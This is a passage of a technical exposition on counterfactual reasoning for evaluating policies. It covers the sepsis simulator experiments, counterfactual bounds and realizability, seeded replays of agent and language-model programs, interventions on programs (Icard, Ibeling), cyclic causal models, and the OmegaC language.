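Oberst and Sontag tried their model on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs and allows three treatments. A patient who leaves hospital counts as +1, one who dies as −1, and one who does neither within 20 steps as 0. They recorded 1,000 patients treated under a nearly optimal policy, then learned a model from these records, leaving out glucose and diabetes. They used that model to derive a new policy, which they expected to be bad.

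The old policy scored 0.31. Simulating the new policy in the learned model gave an estimate of 0.81, but the new policy's true score in the simulator was −0.27. These are averages over 100 repetitions of the experiment. Replaying the recorded patients with Gumbel-max noise gave a similarly optimistic estimate.

In Sokoban the functions were correct and only the distribution of starting boards was wrong, so inferring the board from real episodes removed most of the error. The sepsis model left out two variables, so its transition probabilities were wrong. The replay used those same probabilities, and inferring the noise can't correct a mistake in the functions.

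The replays helped locate the mistake. About 10% of the recorded patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. A doctor can check these claims against the patients' charts. In the case that Oberst and Sontag examine, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model could not represent this danger, and it predicted a quick discharge because patients whose other vital signs were normal had usually gone home once treatment stopped.

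### Choosing the assumption openly, or avoiding it

In a structural causal model, the same equation determines both the results of experiments and the counterfactuals, so it is easy to change one by accident when trying to change the other. De Lara separates them by giving each patient a curve of outcomes, with one value for every possible dose, and putting a probability distribution over these curves. Experiments determine how the values are distributed at each dose. The modeler then chooses separately how one patient's values at different doses are related.

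To make this choice, the analyst specifies how the values at different doses are related on a standard scale, where they have the same normal distribution at every dose. An increasing function for each dose then converts the standard values into the distribution that the trial measured. Different choices give different counterfactuals but the same predictions for every experiment. For Alice, for example, a moderate correlation between nearby doses gives a distribution centred on a health of about 8.0 at a dose of 6, between the 6.9 and 12.6 of the other two models.

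De Lara's method needs a known causal graph without hidden common causes. It does not determine which counterfactual assumption to use, but the assumption is visible, so a reader can try another. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated robots. Two models may match on every visible movement and still have different hidden friction or contact behind the same movement. Repeating the same episode with another action then means something different in each model.

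We can instead compute the range of answers that the data allow. For patients who got worse on drug A, the probability of recovery on drug B is 0 under the ordered line and 0.42 under Gumbel-max. The trial probabilities alone allow anything from 0 to 1. If we assume stability but not the Gumbel-max formula, the range narrows to 0.4–0.8.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives formulas for bounds of this kind in whole decision processes. Calculating the bounds directly would mean considering every possible mechanism, each of which assigns a next state to every state-action pair. With 10 states and 20 such pairs, there are 10²⁰ mechanisms. The formulas avoid this calculation and don't require choosing one model, but they do assume stability and a form of monotonicity. Lally and colleagues extend the bounds to cases where the transition probabilities are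 themselves uncertain, which is normal when they are estimated from a limited number of records. Accounting for this uncertainty can only widen the bounds, and two policies whose ranges overlap may be impossible to rank.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Experimenters can physically sample from some counterfactual distributions. In *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim ask which ones, assuming that an individual case, such as a patient, can go through each causal mechanism at most once.

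An experimenter can sometimes record which treatment a person was about to choose and then assign the treatment at random. Each sample then pairs the intended choice with the outcome under the assigned treatment, and this combination is counterfactual whenever the intended and assigned treatments differ.

Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a drug court that sends offenders to counselling or peer support. The judge's choices work for 75% of high-risk offenders and 25% of low-risk ones, while the best treatment according to a randomised trial works for 60% of each group. Following the judge for high-risk offenders and the trial for the rest works for 63% overall. But recording the judge's choice before assigning treatments shows that low-risk offenders do better with the opposite of that choice. Following the judge for high-risk offenders and doing the opposite for low-risk ones works for 75%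 overall.

Another technique changes only the input to one mechanism. Suppose auditors want to know whether software that issues speeding tickets is biased against red cars. They can recolour a car in the video without affecting how its driver drove. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) states that, in general, the mechanism must receive the information through an interface the experimenter can manipulate.

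Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that even with every experiment of these kinds available, researchers cannot obtain a counterfactual distribution that requires the same variable, or any of its causes, under two different conditions. For example, they cannot observe one patient's outcome both with and without the drug.

### When the agent can be run again

Software is an exception to the rule that each mechanism runs only once. A program that uses random numbers usually computes them from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the code, the seed and the input can repeat the run exactly, or change the input and keep the same random numbers. They can therefore see how an agent acts on two different observations with the same random numbers, which is impossible with a judge.

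Being able to run the agent's program removes the need to infer the agent's noise, but not the environment's. A dispatcher can run the van's program on both forecasts for a past morning and see both routes. But the dispatcher can't go back and send the van through the valley that morning, so they have to infer whether there was a jam unless someone measured the traffic.

Suppose the two mechanisms in the drug table were programs that printed "worse", "same" and "recovered" with identical frequencies. No number of ordinary runs would distinguish them, but we could tell them apart by reading their code or by running each one twice with the same seed and different probabilities. The Gumbel-max answers are wrong for a program that uses the ordered line.

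A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate code called the sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a Gumbel-max sampler and reuses its random numbers when the input changes. If token "A" had a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for "B" and the sampler chose "A", it will choose "A" again when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. With fresh random numbers, it would switch to "B" 30% of the time.

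If nobody saved the random numbers, one can infer them from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this to find how a given sentence would have read if the model had been altered. The result depends on the Gumbel-max assumption unless the original sampler actually used Gumbel-max sampling.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always makes the observed token more probable than it would be in a fresh draw. This can mislead when the text expresses a decision. Suppose an agent answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, and we ask what it would have answered with the options in reverse order. The method still favours the token "B", even though "B" now labels a different option.

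A seed often covers only part of the system. *TRACER* (2026), which trains agents that use software tools, seeds all of its own random choices but notes that this can't make a remote model or a live service respond the same way twice. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measures this noise. It replays social deduction games from saved points to see how changing one player's wording affects the others. The language model that plays the game can vary its answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the study also replays each point without any change and compares the two kinds of replay. It reuses the stored responses from before the first changed speech and generates new ones after that.

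Averaging over several replays reduces random noise but doesn't remove a consistent error. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tests this with programming agents by replacing some of the replayed outputs with ones from other runs. The agents' success rate on 500 tasks fell gradually with more replacements, and using two counterfactual samples instead of one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The replacements were roughly symmetric, so they mostly added random variation. By contrast, if a restored environment were always slightly slower than the original, every replay would have the same bias, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

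Many of these replays restore a saved state and continue with fresh random numbers, which estimates how well another action does on average from that point. A counterfactual about the recorded episode, like the one about the van, needs the same random numbers as before. The average doesn't depend on how the noise in the two continuations is related, so *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) lets them share future random numbers as long as each continuation, taken alone, has the correct probabilities. For a single episode, the result does depend on that relation, as the coin example showed. Reusing the seed gives the counterfactual result only if each random number serves the same purpose in both runs, and a program that takes another branch may draw its numbers in a different order.

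## What it means to intervene on a running program

The equations for the van already form a small program that sets the storm, the forecast, the jam, the route and the lateness, in that order and once each. Any finite structural causal model without cycles can be written this way. If we order the variables so that each comes after its parents, the functions become a list of assignments, and every run carries out the same lines in the same order. The rule for lateness contains an "if", but it affects only the value of L, not which lines run.

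A program with loops and branches can take the same form if we know a limit on how long it can run. If a loop repeats at most fifty times, we can write out its body fifty times. We can replace a branch with lines that always run and that assign "not set" to any variable the branch would have skipped. Without a known limit, no finite list of variables covers every run. The number of variables may depend on values the program computes, a procedure may call itself any number of times (recursion), and the run may never end.

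*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) gives an example with an open-ended number of variables. Students arrive for an exam, most without a pencil. A student is prepared if they brought one or if there are enough spares for everyone who needs one. All the students are in fact prepared, and the counterfactual question is whether they would all have been prepared if five more had come. Icard's program picks the number of students at random and then loops over them. The five extra students need variables that the original run never set, but the program creates them as it runs, so the modeler doesn't have to set a maximum number of students in advance.

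The answer depends on whether the exam has a system that guarantees as many spare pencils as students. If it does, the extra students would certainly have been prepared. If it doesn't, there happened to be enough pencils, and there might not have been enough for five more students. Suppose that half of all exams have the system, and that everyone is prepared at one in twenty of the exams without it. Learning that everyone is prepared then raises the probability of the system from 0.5 to 0.5/0.525, or about 0.95. The probability that the larger group would have been prepared is therefore at least 0.95.

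### Holding a variable fixed for the whole run

In a structural causal model, do(X=x) replaces the one function that computes X. A program may write to X on several lines or on every round of a loop, so there may be no single function to replace. Icard therefore defines an intervention as setting chosen variables to chosen values at the start of the run and ignoring every attempt the program makes to write to them.

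He states this for Turing machines, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each variable has its own cells on the tape. Before every instruction, the modified machine checks whether the current cell belongs to one of the chosen variables. If it does, the machine carries out the instruction as usual but leaves the cell unchanged.

Formally, an intervention takes the code of one program and returns the code of another. If we hold the van's route at "valley", we run a second program whose code differs from program A's. We never suppose that A itself returns "valley" when the forecast is clear, so we don't contradict what we know about A's source code. But the result is a fact about the second program, and we need a further argument to treat it as a fact about what A could have done.

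The definition only allows holding variables at constant values, but most policies respond to what the agent observes. We can still intervene on such a policy if the program looks up its action in a table stored in its variables. The van's table has one entry for a clear forecast and one for a storm. Holding both entries at "valley" makes the van always take the valley. Holding the clear entry at "valley" and the storm entry at "pass" gives the reverse of π_A.

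Icard acknowledges that this approach does not clearly distinguish causal dependence from other kinds. In the exam program, the number of students determines whether a twentieth student exists, which is not a causal effect in the ordinary sense. The approach would also treat "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" in the same way as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". He sees this as an advantage for modelling ordinary speech, which mixes the two kinds of dependence. An evaluator who wants only the causal effects of a policy needs another way to identify them.

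### The tortoise and the hare

Icard also describes a race in which the tortoise starts at position 1 and the hare at position 0. In each round, the tortoise moves forward by 1, and the hare stays where it is with probability 3/4 or jumps with probability 1/4. A jump covers between 1 and 7 places, all equally likely. The program repeats these rounds as long as the hare is behind. Each animal's position at each time has its own variable, so H₁ is the hare's position at time 1.

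The hare catches up by time 2 with a probability of about 0.36. If we hold H₁ at 1, this probability falls to about 0.21, even though the hare is usually still at 0 at time 1. It falls because the hare has a 0.21 chance of catching the tortoise in the first round of an ordinary race, and holding H₁ at 1 removes that chance.

Suppose we have a record of a race in which the hare caught up at time 3, and we ask what would have happened if it had not moved in the first round. Abduction recovers the random choices: a jump of 1, no jump, and a jump of 3. We then hold H₁ at 0 and run the program again with the same choices.

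| Time | Tortoise | Random choice for the hare | Hare in the recorded race | Hare with H₁ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | jump of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | no jump | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | jump of 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | unknown | race over | 3, or further after a jump |

In the first round, the modified program still draws the jump of 1 but ignores the result. Each later round therefore uses the same random number as before, and the hare still jumps by 3 in the third round. This puts the hare at 3 when the tortoise is at 4, so the hare would not have caught up by time 3.

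To catch up at time 4, the hare would have to jump at least 2 places. It jumps with probability 1/4, and six of the seven possible distances are long enough, so the probability is 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about 0.21. The recorded race ended before the fourth round, so that round's random numbers keep their original probabilities. Without any record, a hare held at 0 at time 1 would catch up by time 4 with a probability of about 0.38. The record lowers this probability because it shows that the hare would not have caught up in the second or third round.

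Whenever another policy would have made an episode last longer than the recorded one, the replay uses inferred random numbers up to the point where the record stops and fresh ones after that. So the answer is still a probability, even if we know the program and have a perfect record.

Ibeling (2018) gives a general definition of such probabilities in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*. All of the program's randomness comes from an endless sequence of coin flips, which the original and the modified program both read. This sequence replaces the shared background variables of a twin network, and the probability of a claim about what would have happened is the probability of drawing a sequence that makes the claim true. The earlier caution about reused seeds also applies, because both programs read the flips by position.

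The race also shows why it matters whether a program halts. The hare jumps a quarter of the time and covers 4 places on average when it does, so its average speed is 1, the same as the tortoise's, and it eventually catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, there would be some chance that the hare never caught up and the program ran forever. The probabilities of the possible results would then add up to less than 1. If the two tortoise speeds were two policies, they would be hard to distinguish using simulations of limited length, and averaging only over finished runs would leave out the cases where the second policy fails.

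### Forcing what would have happened anyway

Let [α]β mean that if we held the variables in α at certain values, β would be true at the end. Structural causal models obey a rule that Pearl calls composition:

([α]β ∧ [α]γ) → [α ∧ β]γ

If α would bring about both β and γ, then α and β together would bring about γ. For equations, suppose that setting A to 1 gives a solution in which B and C are both 1. If we also replace B's equation with B = 1, that solution still satisfies every equation. If there is only one solution, it must be the same one, so C is still 1.

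Programs can break this rule, as Icard shows with a story about three neighbours. If Alf is in trouble, Bea and Cam each want to help him unless the other is already there. Each looks once to see whether the other is helping, then gets ready and goes without looking again. The variables are A (Alf is in trouble), B (Bea goes), C (Cam goes), D (Bea intends to go) and E (Cam intends to go). They all start at 0, and := sets the variable on the left to the value on the right.

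| Line of the program | Holding A at 1 | Holding A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1 | Cam isn't there, so D becomes 1 | Cam isn't there, so D becomes 1 |
| if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1 | Bea isn't there, so E becomes 1 | Bea is there, so E stays 0 |
| B := D | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| C := E | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go. Composition fails because B, the variable for whether Bea goes, is 0 when Cam checks it in the first run and becomes 1 only later. If B is held at 1 from the start, Cam sees a 1 and does not go.

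We get a different result if we read the four lines as equations. When A is 1, the equations have two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam goes. The program ends with both of them going, which is not a solution.

One could object that the two statements about Bea refer to different times. The conflict disappears if we use one variable for whether she is there when Cam looks and another for whether she goes later. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, agree that this works but think requiring explicit times everywhere is too strict. They also point out that we may not know how a program works inside. An image generator might draw a blue sky with clouds when asked for a city, but no clouds when asked for a city with a blue sky.

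When evaluating a policy from its source code, it is worth specifying when an intervention sets a variable as well as the value it sets. Suppose a van's program leaves the route blank at first, checks the tyres if the route is blank, and only then picks the pass. If we hold the route at "pass" from the start, the program skips the tyre check, and the van may be late even though it took the same road as on the recorded morning. Comparing the record with a run in which we hold the route at "valley" from the start would therefore mix the effect of the road with the effect of the missing check. A simple test for this problem is to hold the action at its recorded value first and see whether the rest of the record comes out the same.

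### The rules that remain

Ibeling and Icard worked out which general rules about such conditionals hold for all programs. They allow programs to be non-deterministic, meaning that the same starting point can lead to several different runs. In their notation, [α]β means that every run that halts ends with β true, and ⟨α⟩β means that at least one run halts with β true. Their axioms are:

| Axiom | In words | Holds for |
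|---|---|---|
| R: [α]α | Whatever we hold fixed is true at the end. | all programs |
| K: [α](β → γ) → ([α]β → [α]γ) | If "β implies γ" is true at the end of every halting run, and so is β, then so is γ. | all programs |
| F: ⟨α⟩β → [α]β | If one run halts with β true, every halting run does. | deterministic programs |
| D: [α]β → ⟨α⟩β | If every halting run ends with β true, at least one run halts with β true. | programs that always halt |

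Ordinary propositional logic also applies, and if β logically implies β′, then [α]β implies [α]β′. Ibeling and Icard prove that these rules are complete, meaning that for each of the four classes of programs, they yield every formula in this language that is true of every program in the class. None of the four systems includes composition. It is also missing when the programs have only a limited amount of memory, so infinity is not the reason it fails.

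For programs that may not halt, we have to drop axiom D. Suppose that under another policy the van's program would search forever for a route. Since no run halts, it is vacuously true that every halting run ends with the van on time, and also that every halting run ends with the van late. So [α](on time) and [α](late) are both true, but we learn nothing about the van from either. An evaluator therefore has to check ⟨α⟩β, which requires a run that halts, before counting β in a policy's favour.

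Each axiom contains only one intervention, α, so what a program does under one intervention has no logical consequences for what it does under another. The completeness proof shows that a program can detect an intervention by flipping a variable and checking whether its value has changed. If it hasn't, an intervention must be holding the variable fixed. The program can test all its variables this way and have a separate branch for every possible intervention, with unrelated results in each. Testing such a program under a hundred policies would reveal nothing about its behaviour under another, and its behaviour under all of them could differ from its behaviour when nobody intervenes.

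### What no algorithm can decide

We might hope to read a program's causal graph off its code instead of testing the program. Icard uses the usual definition, in which X is a direct cause of Y if changing X can change Y while we hold every other variable fixed. In the program for Bea and Cam, for example, A is a direct cause of D and E but affects B and C only through them.

Icard proves that direct causation is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every true case but can't always rule out a false one. To confirm that X is a direct cause of Y, we can go through all pairs of interventions that differ only in X, running them side by side so that one endless run doesn't block the others. The search eventually finds a pair that gives different values for Y if one exists, and otherwise it never ends.

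No algorithm can find the direct causes in every program. Given any program P, we can build a new program that runs P on the value of X and writes the result to Y. In the new program, X is a direct cause of Y unless P gives the same result for every input. A general algorithm for finding direct causes could therefore be used to determine which programs compute constant functions, which is known to be impossible.

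This limits a shortcut from the twin network, where we merged the variables that a change of policy doesn't affect. We can identify those variables from the equations of a finite model, but no algorithm can identify all of them for programs in general. To be safe, we can keep two copies of every variable that any line of code might connect to the change, though some of the copies will be unnecessary.

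Ibeling and Icard also prove that, when α and β don't contradict each other, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the conditional ⟨α⟩β is true. In a simple case, we start with any program that doesn't use the variables in α or β and add a last line that makes β true. The conditional is then true exactly if the original program halts, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can decide for every program.

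In contrast, an algorithm can always determine whether a list of conditionals is consistent, meaning that some program makes all of them true. Ibeling and Icard show that this problem is NP-complete, like the same problem in propositional logic. It is much easier because the conditionals for different interventions are independent, so the algorithm only needs to search short programs with one branch for each intervention.

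We can evaluate a policy by running the modified program until it halts. If it hasn't halted yet, it may halt later or run forever. Limiting the number of steps ensures that every run ends, but we are then evaluating how the agent would have done within that limit.

### Programs that behave like equations

In a later paper, Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, identify a class of programs for which the usual causal logic holds even with infinitely many variables. These programs write each variable only once and never change it afterwards. They also meet three further conditions:

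- Under every computable intervention, each variable gets a value after a finite time. The program as a whole may run forever, since it has infinitely many variables to fill in.
- Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing.
- There is a computable way to give every variable a time, so that a variable can influence only variables with later times. Ibeling and Icard call such a program monotone.

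They prove that every program of this kind has a matching system of equations that gives the same results under every computable intervention, and that every computable system of equations with such an order has a matching program. To turn equations into a program, we compute each variable when it is needed, after computing any earlier variables it depends on. This always ends because the times are whole numbers and can't decrease forever. To get the equation for X from a program, we hold all the other variables at given values, run the program, and see what it writes to X.

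Composition holds again for this class, as does recursiveness, a rule that excludes circles of influence. The program for Bea and Cam is not in the class because it reads B and later changes it. If the program uses separate variables for "Bea is there at first" and "Bea goes", it no longer overwrites anything and the circle is gone. Holding "Bea goes" at 1 then doesn't change Cam's decision, while holding "Bea is there at first" at 1 keeps him at home.

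The race program needs only small fixes. It has to choose the hare's jump before it writes the new position, and it has to fill in all later positions with "race over" once the hare has caught up. We can treat the coin flips as additional variables with the earliest times.

If an evaluator builds a simulator in this way, imposing the recorded actions again reproduces the recorded outcome, as long as the random numbers are the same. Changing an action at one time also leaves every other variable with the same or an earlier time unchanged, so the two scenarios can share those variables. The programmer has to build in both properties, because no algorithm can check every existing program for them. Ibeling and Icard leave open which rules hold for programs that would otherwise qualify but crash under some interventions.

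### Feedback loops and their twins

Some systems have causal cycles that we want to keep, like the one between the price of coffee and the demand for it. We can think of the equations for such a system as a loop that updates all the values until they stop changing. The values at which the loop settles are the solution, but there may be no solution, or more than one.

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example in which an intervention removes the solution:

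x₁ = x₂ + e₁, x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂, x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Without an intervention, substituting the third equation into the second gives x₂ = e₂ + e₃, and the other two values follow. If an intervention sets x₃ to 1, the remaining equations are x₁ = x₂ + e₁ and x₂ = x₁ + 1 + e₂, which can both be true only if e₁ + e₂ = −1. This has probability zero because the background variables are normally distributed. Before the intervention, x₃ balanced the feedback between x₁ and x₂ that reinforces both, and holding x₃ constant removes that balance.

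A change of policy can have the same effect in the coffee example. Demand there is q = −1.8p + ε_q, so every dollar off the price adds 1.8 units of demand. Suppose the government lowers the price by 5/9 of a dollar for every extra unit of demand. Each extra unit then lowers the price just enough to create another extra unit, and the equations almost never have a solution. When they have none, the model doesn't determine how much coffee people would have bought under the policy.

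Other models have more than one solution. If x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e₁² and x₂ = x₁, then both variables can equal e₁ or both can equal −e₁. The background variables do not determine the outcome, so knowing all of them would not settle a counterfactual.

We can build a twin network for a cyclic model as before, but the twin may not have exactly one solution after we change it. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, use "simple" models, in which any subset of the variables has exactly one solution once we know the values of the others. All acyclic models are simple. According to Bongers and others (2021), whom they cite, a simple model stays simple when we set variables to constants or form its twin.

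Saha and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees simplicity. Let x and y be any two settings of the model's variables, and let f(x, e) be the result of updating x once with background values e. The condition is that there is a number κ below 1 such that

‖f(x, e) − f(y, e)‖ ≤ κ ‖x − y‖

where the double bars measure distance. Each update brings any two settings closer together by at least the factor κ, so the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts.

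A policy can also multiply a variable's usual value by a number a and add a number b, such as by giving every patient a slightly smaller dose than the doctor would have chosen. If the condition holds and a is between −1 and 1, the twin has exactly one solution after the change. Setting a to 0 gives the ordinary do(X=b).

One of the motivating policies is to give everyone 20% more of a drug, so a = 1.2, which is outside the range of the theorem. The same proof works if 1.2κ < 1, because the updates then still bring settings closer together.

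The condition is also stricter than necessary. The coffee model fails it because a change of 1 in the price changes demand by 1.8. Yet the model is simple, and its twin has exactly one solution when the government fixes the price. For a small linear model like this one, it is easier to solve the equations under each policy and check that there is exactly one solution.

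## Running the factual and the changed program together

When a model has no fixed list of variables, we can still build a twin by hand. We copy the program, edit the copy, give both versions the same random numbers, and keep only the runs in which the original matches the record. But we need another edited copy for every new question. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents OmegaC, a programming language in which a single operator replaces this copying.

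OmegaC is a probabilistic programming language, so a program describes a random process and built-in methods compute probabilities from it, given some evidence. It allows recursion, so the number of variables can differ from run to run. It is also purely functional, meaning that a program defines each variable and never overwrites it. The trouble with Bea and Cam came from a variable whose value changed after Cam looked at it. In OmegaC, the programmer has to use two variables for this, and an intervention can replace the definition of either one.

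### Changing a definition after the fact

The operator is written t | do(x → s), and it gives the value that t would have had if the program had defined x as s. The difficulty is that t may depend on x only through values that the program has already computed. Tavares and colleagues give this example:

let x = 0 in let y = x in (y | do(x → 1))

The result should be 1, since y is defined as x. Most programming languages would return 0 because they evaluate eagerly, computing each value as soon as they reach its definition and storing only the result. By the time the program reaches the do, y is just the number 0, with no record that it came from x.

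OmegaC uses lazy evaluation instead. It stores the definition of y with an environment that records what every name meant where y was defined, and computes a value only when it is needed. To run do(x → 1), it copies the current environment and replaces the definition of x throughout the copy, including inside the environments stored with other definitions. It then computes y in the changed copy.

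A slightly longer expression from the paper uses both versions of y:

let x = 0 in let y = x + 1 in y + (y | do(x → −1))

1. The program stores x with the definition 0.
2. It stores y with the definition x + 1 and an environment in which x is 0.
3. It computes the first y in the sum, which is 0 + 1 = 1.
4. For the second y, it copies the environment and changes x to −1, both at the top level and in the environment stored with y.
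5. It computes x + 1 in the changed copy, which gives 0. The sum is 1 + 0 = 1.

Under eager evaluation, both values of y would be 1 and the sum would be 2. The original environment still exists after step 4, so the program can use both the actual and the changed value, just as the van's twin network contains both L and L*.

### Adding chance and evidence

In OmegaC, a random variable is an ordinary function of ω, which contains all the random numbers for one run. Here ω plays the same role as u, the full setting of the background variables. A variable's original and changed versions are both functions of ω, so evaluating them at the same ω gives two versions of the same case.

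Conditioning also uses a bar. The expression t | E is a function that returns t(ω) if the evidence E is true at ω and is undefined otherwise. We can think of the language as drawing ω repeatedly and discarding every draw that gives an undefined result. The implementation instead uses a faster, approximate method based on how close each run comes to satisfying the evidence.

The paper illustrates this with a guessing game. A player picks a number c, the program draws ω from the whole numbers 0 to 6, and the player wins if c is within 1 of ω. The player picked 1 and lost. Would 4 have won? If x is the result of the game, the query is

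(x | do(c → 4)) | x = lost

The player loses with a guess of 1 when ω is 3, 4, 5 or 6. A guess of 4 would have won when ω is 3, 4 or 5, so the probability that it would have won, given the loss, is 3/4. Before the draw, a guess of 4 wins with probability 3/7, the same as a guess of 1.

The position of the brackets matters. The evidence refers to the original x, so the change to c does not affect it. If we wrote (x | x = lost) | do(c → 4) instead, the do would also change the x in the evidence. The query would then compute how often a player who loses with 4 wins with 4, which is 0.

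### Replacing the van's policy

A variable in OmegaC can stand for a function as well as a number, and do can replace it in the same way. This allows us to replace a whole policy. Here is the van's model, with small changes to the notation for readability:

```
let storm    = ~ bern(0.3),
    wrong    = ~ bern(0.2),
    jam      = ~ bern(0.25),
    forecast = storm xor wrong,
    policy   = λ f . if f then valley else pass,
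    route    = policy(forecast),
    late     = (route == pass and storm)
               or (route == valley and jam)
in  (late | do(policy → λ f . valley)) | late
```

The expression bern(0.3) is true with probability 0.3, and the sign ~ gives each variable its own random number. The expression λ f . valley is a function that takes f and returns "valley". The last line is a query for the probability that the van would have been late under the policy of always taking the valley, given that it was actually late. The probability is 0.71, as before. If we add the evidence that the forecast was "clear", it falls to 0.25.

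The change reaches every definition that depends on the policy, and the other definitions give the same values in both versions, so nobody had to draw the twin network or work out which variables to copy.

A replacement can also refer to the original. The change do(policy → λ f . policy(not f)) gives the reverse of program A without restating A's rule. Tavares and colleagues use the same feature for a change that takes effect only some of the time. Suppose the dispatcher orders the van into the valley, but the driver obeys only 80% of the time and otherwise takes the usual route:

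do(route → if ~ bern(0.8) then valley else route)

On the mornings when the van was late, it would still have been late with probability 0.71 if the driver obeyed, and with probability 1 if the driver did not. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2, or about 0.77.

### A crash, a border and too many rabbits

Tavares and colleagues' main example is a court case. A car has hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle, and the only evidence is one frame of video. The question is whether the crash would have happened if the driver had kept to the speed limit. The model starts with probability distributions over the speeds and positions of the car and the pedestrian. A driver function brakes hard if the pedestrian is visible and otherwise keeps the same speed, and another function draws each scene as an image. The query conditions on the crash and the frame, then sets the car's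 initial speed to the limit. The result was a high probability that the car would still have hit the pedestrian.

One more line of code computes what would have happened if the obstacle had been somewhere else. The driver is also a named function, so we could replace it with one that slows down near obstacles, although the paper doesn't do this. The conclusion about the speed limit depends on the driver function, because a real driver at a lower speed might have reacted differently.

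A second study concerns three imaginary islands. The government of the southern island is considering a barrier against the northern island and wants to know how past migration would have differed if the barrier had existed. Each inhabitant moves around a 7 by 6 grid for 100 steps, following a plan computed from a reward for being in each cell. The rewards are random and depend on where the person was born. The query conditions on a made-up migration record, which gives information about the rewards, and then adds the barrier. The results are sample tables of how long people from each island spend in each place, with and without the barrier.

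In this study, each agent works out its policy from its rewards and the map, so adding a barrier to the map can change the policy while the rewards stay the same. An evaluator who held the recorded policies fixed would predict that the agents walk into the barrier.

In an earlier version of the paper, Tavares and colleagues consider a forest with too many rabbits. Two differential equations describe how the numbers of rabbits and wolves affect each other, and a recursive function called euler computes both populations step by step. The programmers replace euler with a version that also changes the populations at a chosen time. One query is about a change now, and another is about what would have happened if someone had added two wolves in the past.

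For the second query, the program adds the wolves at the time the wolf population peaked in the unchanged run. The intervention therefore depends on what actually happened. The original twin network could express this dependence only with an extra arrow from the actual half to the changed half. Such a policy may use information that nobody had at the time, so its results don't show what a real decision-maker could have achieved.

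The results are histograms of the difference between the changed and unchanged populations. The printed code has mistakes. For the change made in the present, the text describes adding prey, but the code halves their number. In the query about the past, the code places `do` outside the condition on the number of rabbits. By the rule from the guessing game, the intervention then applies to the evidence as well, so the query covers forests that would have had too many rabbits even with the extra wolves.

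None of the three studies compares its answer with a known correct answer. They show that such questions take only a few lines to write, but the answers are only as accurate as the simulations.

### Why do is not shorthand

Programming languages often include shorthand that expands in place into more basic instructions. Tavares and colleagues prove that `do` can't be shorthand of this kind, using a method from the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen. The method is to find two pieces of code that behave identically in every program without the new operator but differently in some program with it. If the operator were shorthand, expanding it would produce a program without the operator in which the two pieces still behave differently, which is impossible.

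The paper compares two pieces of code that each take a function `f` and return another function. The first returns a function that computes `f(0)` when called. The second gives `f(0)` a name and returns a function that looks up this name. The two behave the same in any program without `do`. The paper then gives a program that sets a variable `p` to 0, passes in a function that returns `p`, and changes `p` to 1 for the final call. The result is 1 with the first piece of code and 0 with the second.

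The proof rules out only local expansion. According to the earlier version, one can always remove a `do` by copying the whole definition of `t` and replacing `x` with its new value throughout the copy, which is how one builds a twin by hand. So `do` doesn't make any new calculation possible. But the proof shows that two pieces of code that are interchangeable in ordinary use can respond differently to the same intervention. The answer to a counterfactual question may therefore depend on how the program is written, even when the policy is the same.

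### Matching the random draws

Reusing a seed can mislead when a change of policy alters which random numbers the program draws. Suppose the van queues at a toll gate on the valley road but not on the pass, and unloads at the end of either route. On the recorded morning, it took the pass and the unloading was unusually slow.

| Draw | Recorded run (pass) | Changed run (valley) |
|---|---|---|
| first | unloading | toll queue |
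| second | none | unloading |

If both runs read the same list of random numbers in order, the first number makes the van's unloading slow in the recorded run but its toll queue long in the changed run.

The solution is to match draws by name. OmegaC extends an earlier language, Omega. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) gives code for Omega in which each random variable has an identifier and reads its own component of ω. The unloading time then comes from the same number in both runs, whatever else the program draws. The recorded run never used the number for the toll queue, so that number keeps its original probabilities. Tavares and colleagues derive each variable's identity from the program's structure.

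The structure may not match what the programmer intended. Suppose a van makes several deliveries in a loop, and each random draw is named by its line of code and the delivery number. If a new policy adds a delivery at the start of the day, the old first delivery becomes the second, and every customer but the last gets the draw that used to belong to the next customer. Naming the draws by customer avoids this, but the programmer has to know to do it.

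The choice of names can also decide the answer. Consider two programs in which a switch X is 0 or 1 and the output Y is a coin flip:

| Program | Had X been 1, given X = 0 and Y = 1 |
|---|---|
| Flip a coin, then return the result for either value of X. | Y would certainly have been 1. |
| If X is 0, flip coin a and return it. If X is 1, flip coin b and return it. | Y would have been 1 with probability 1/2. |

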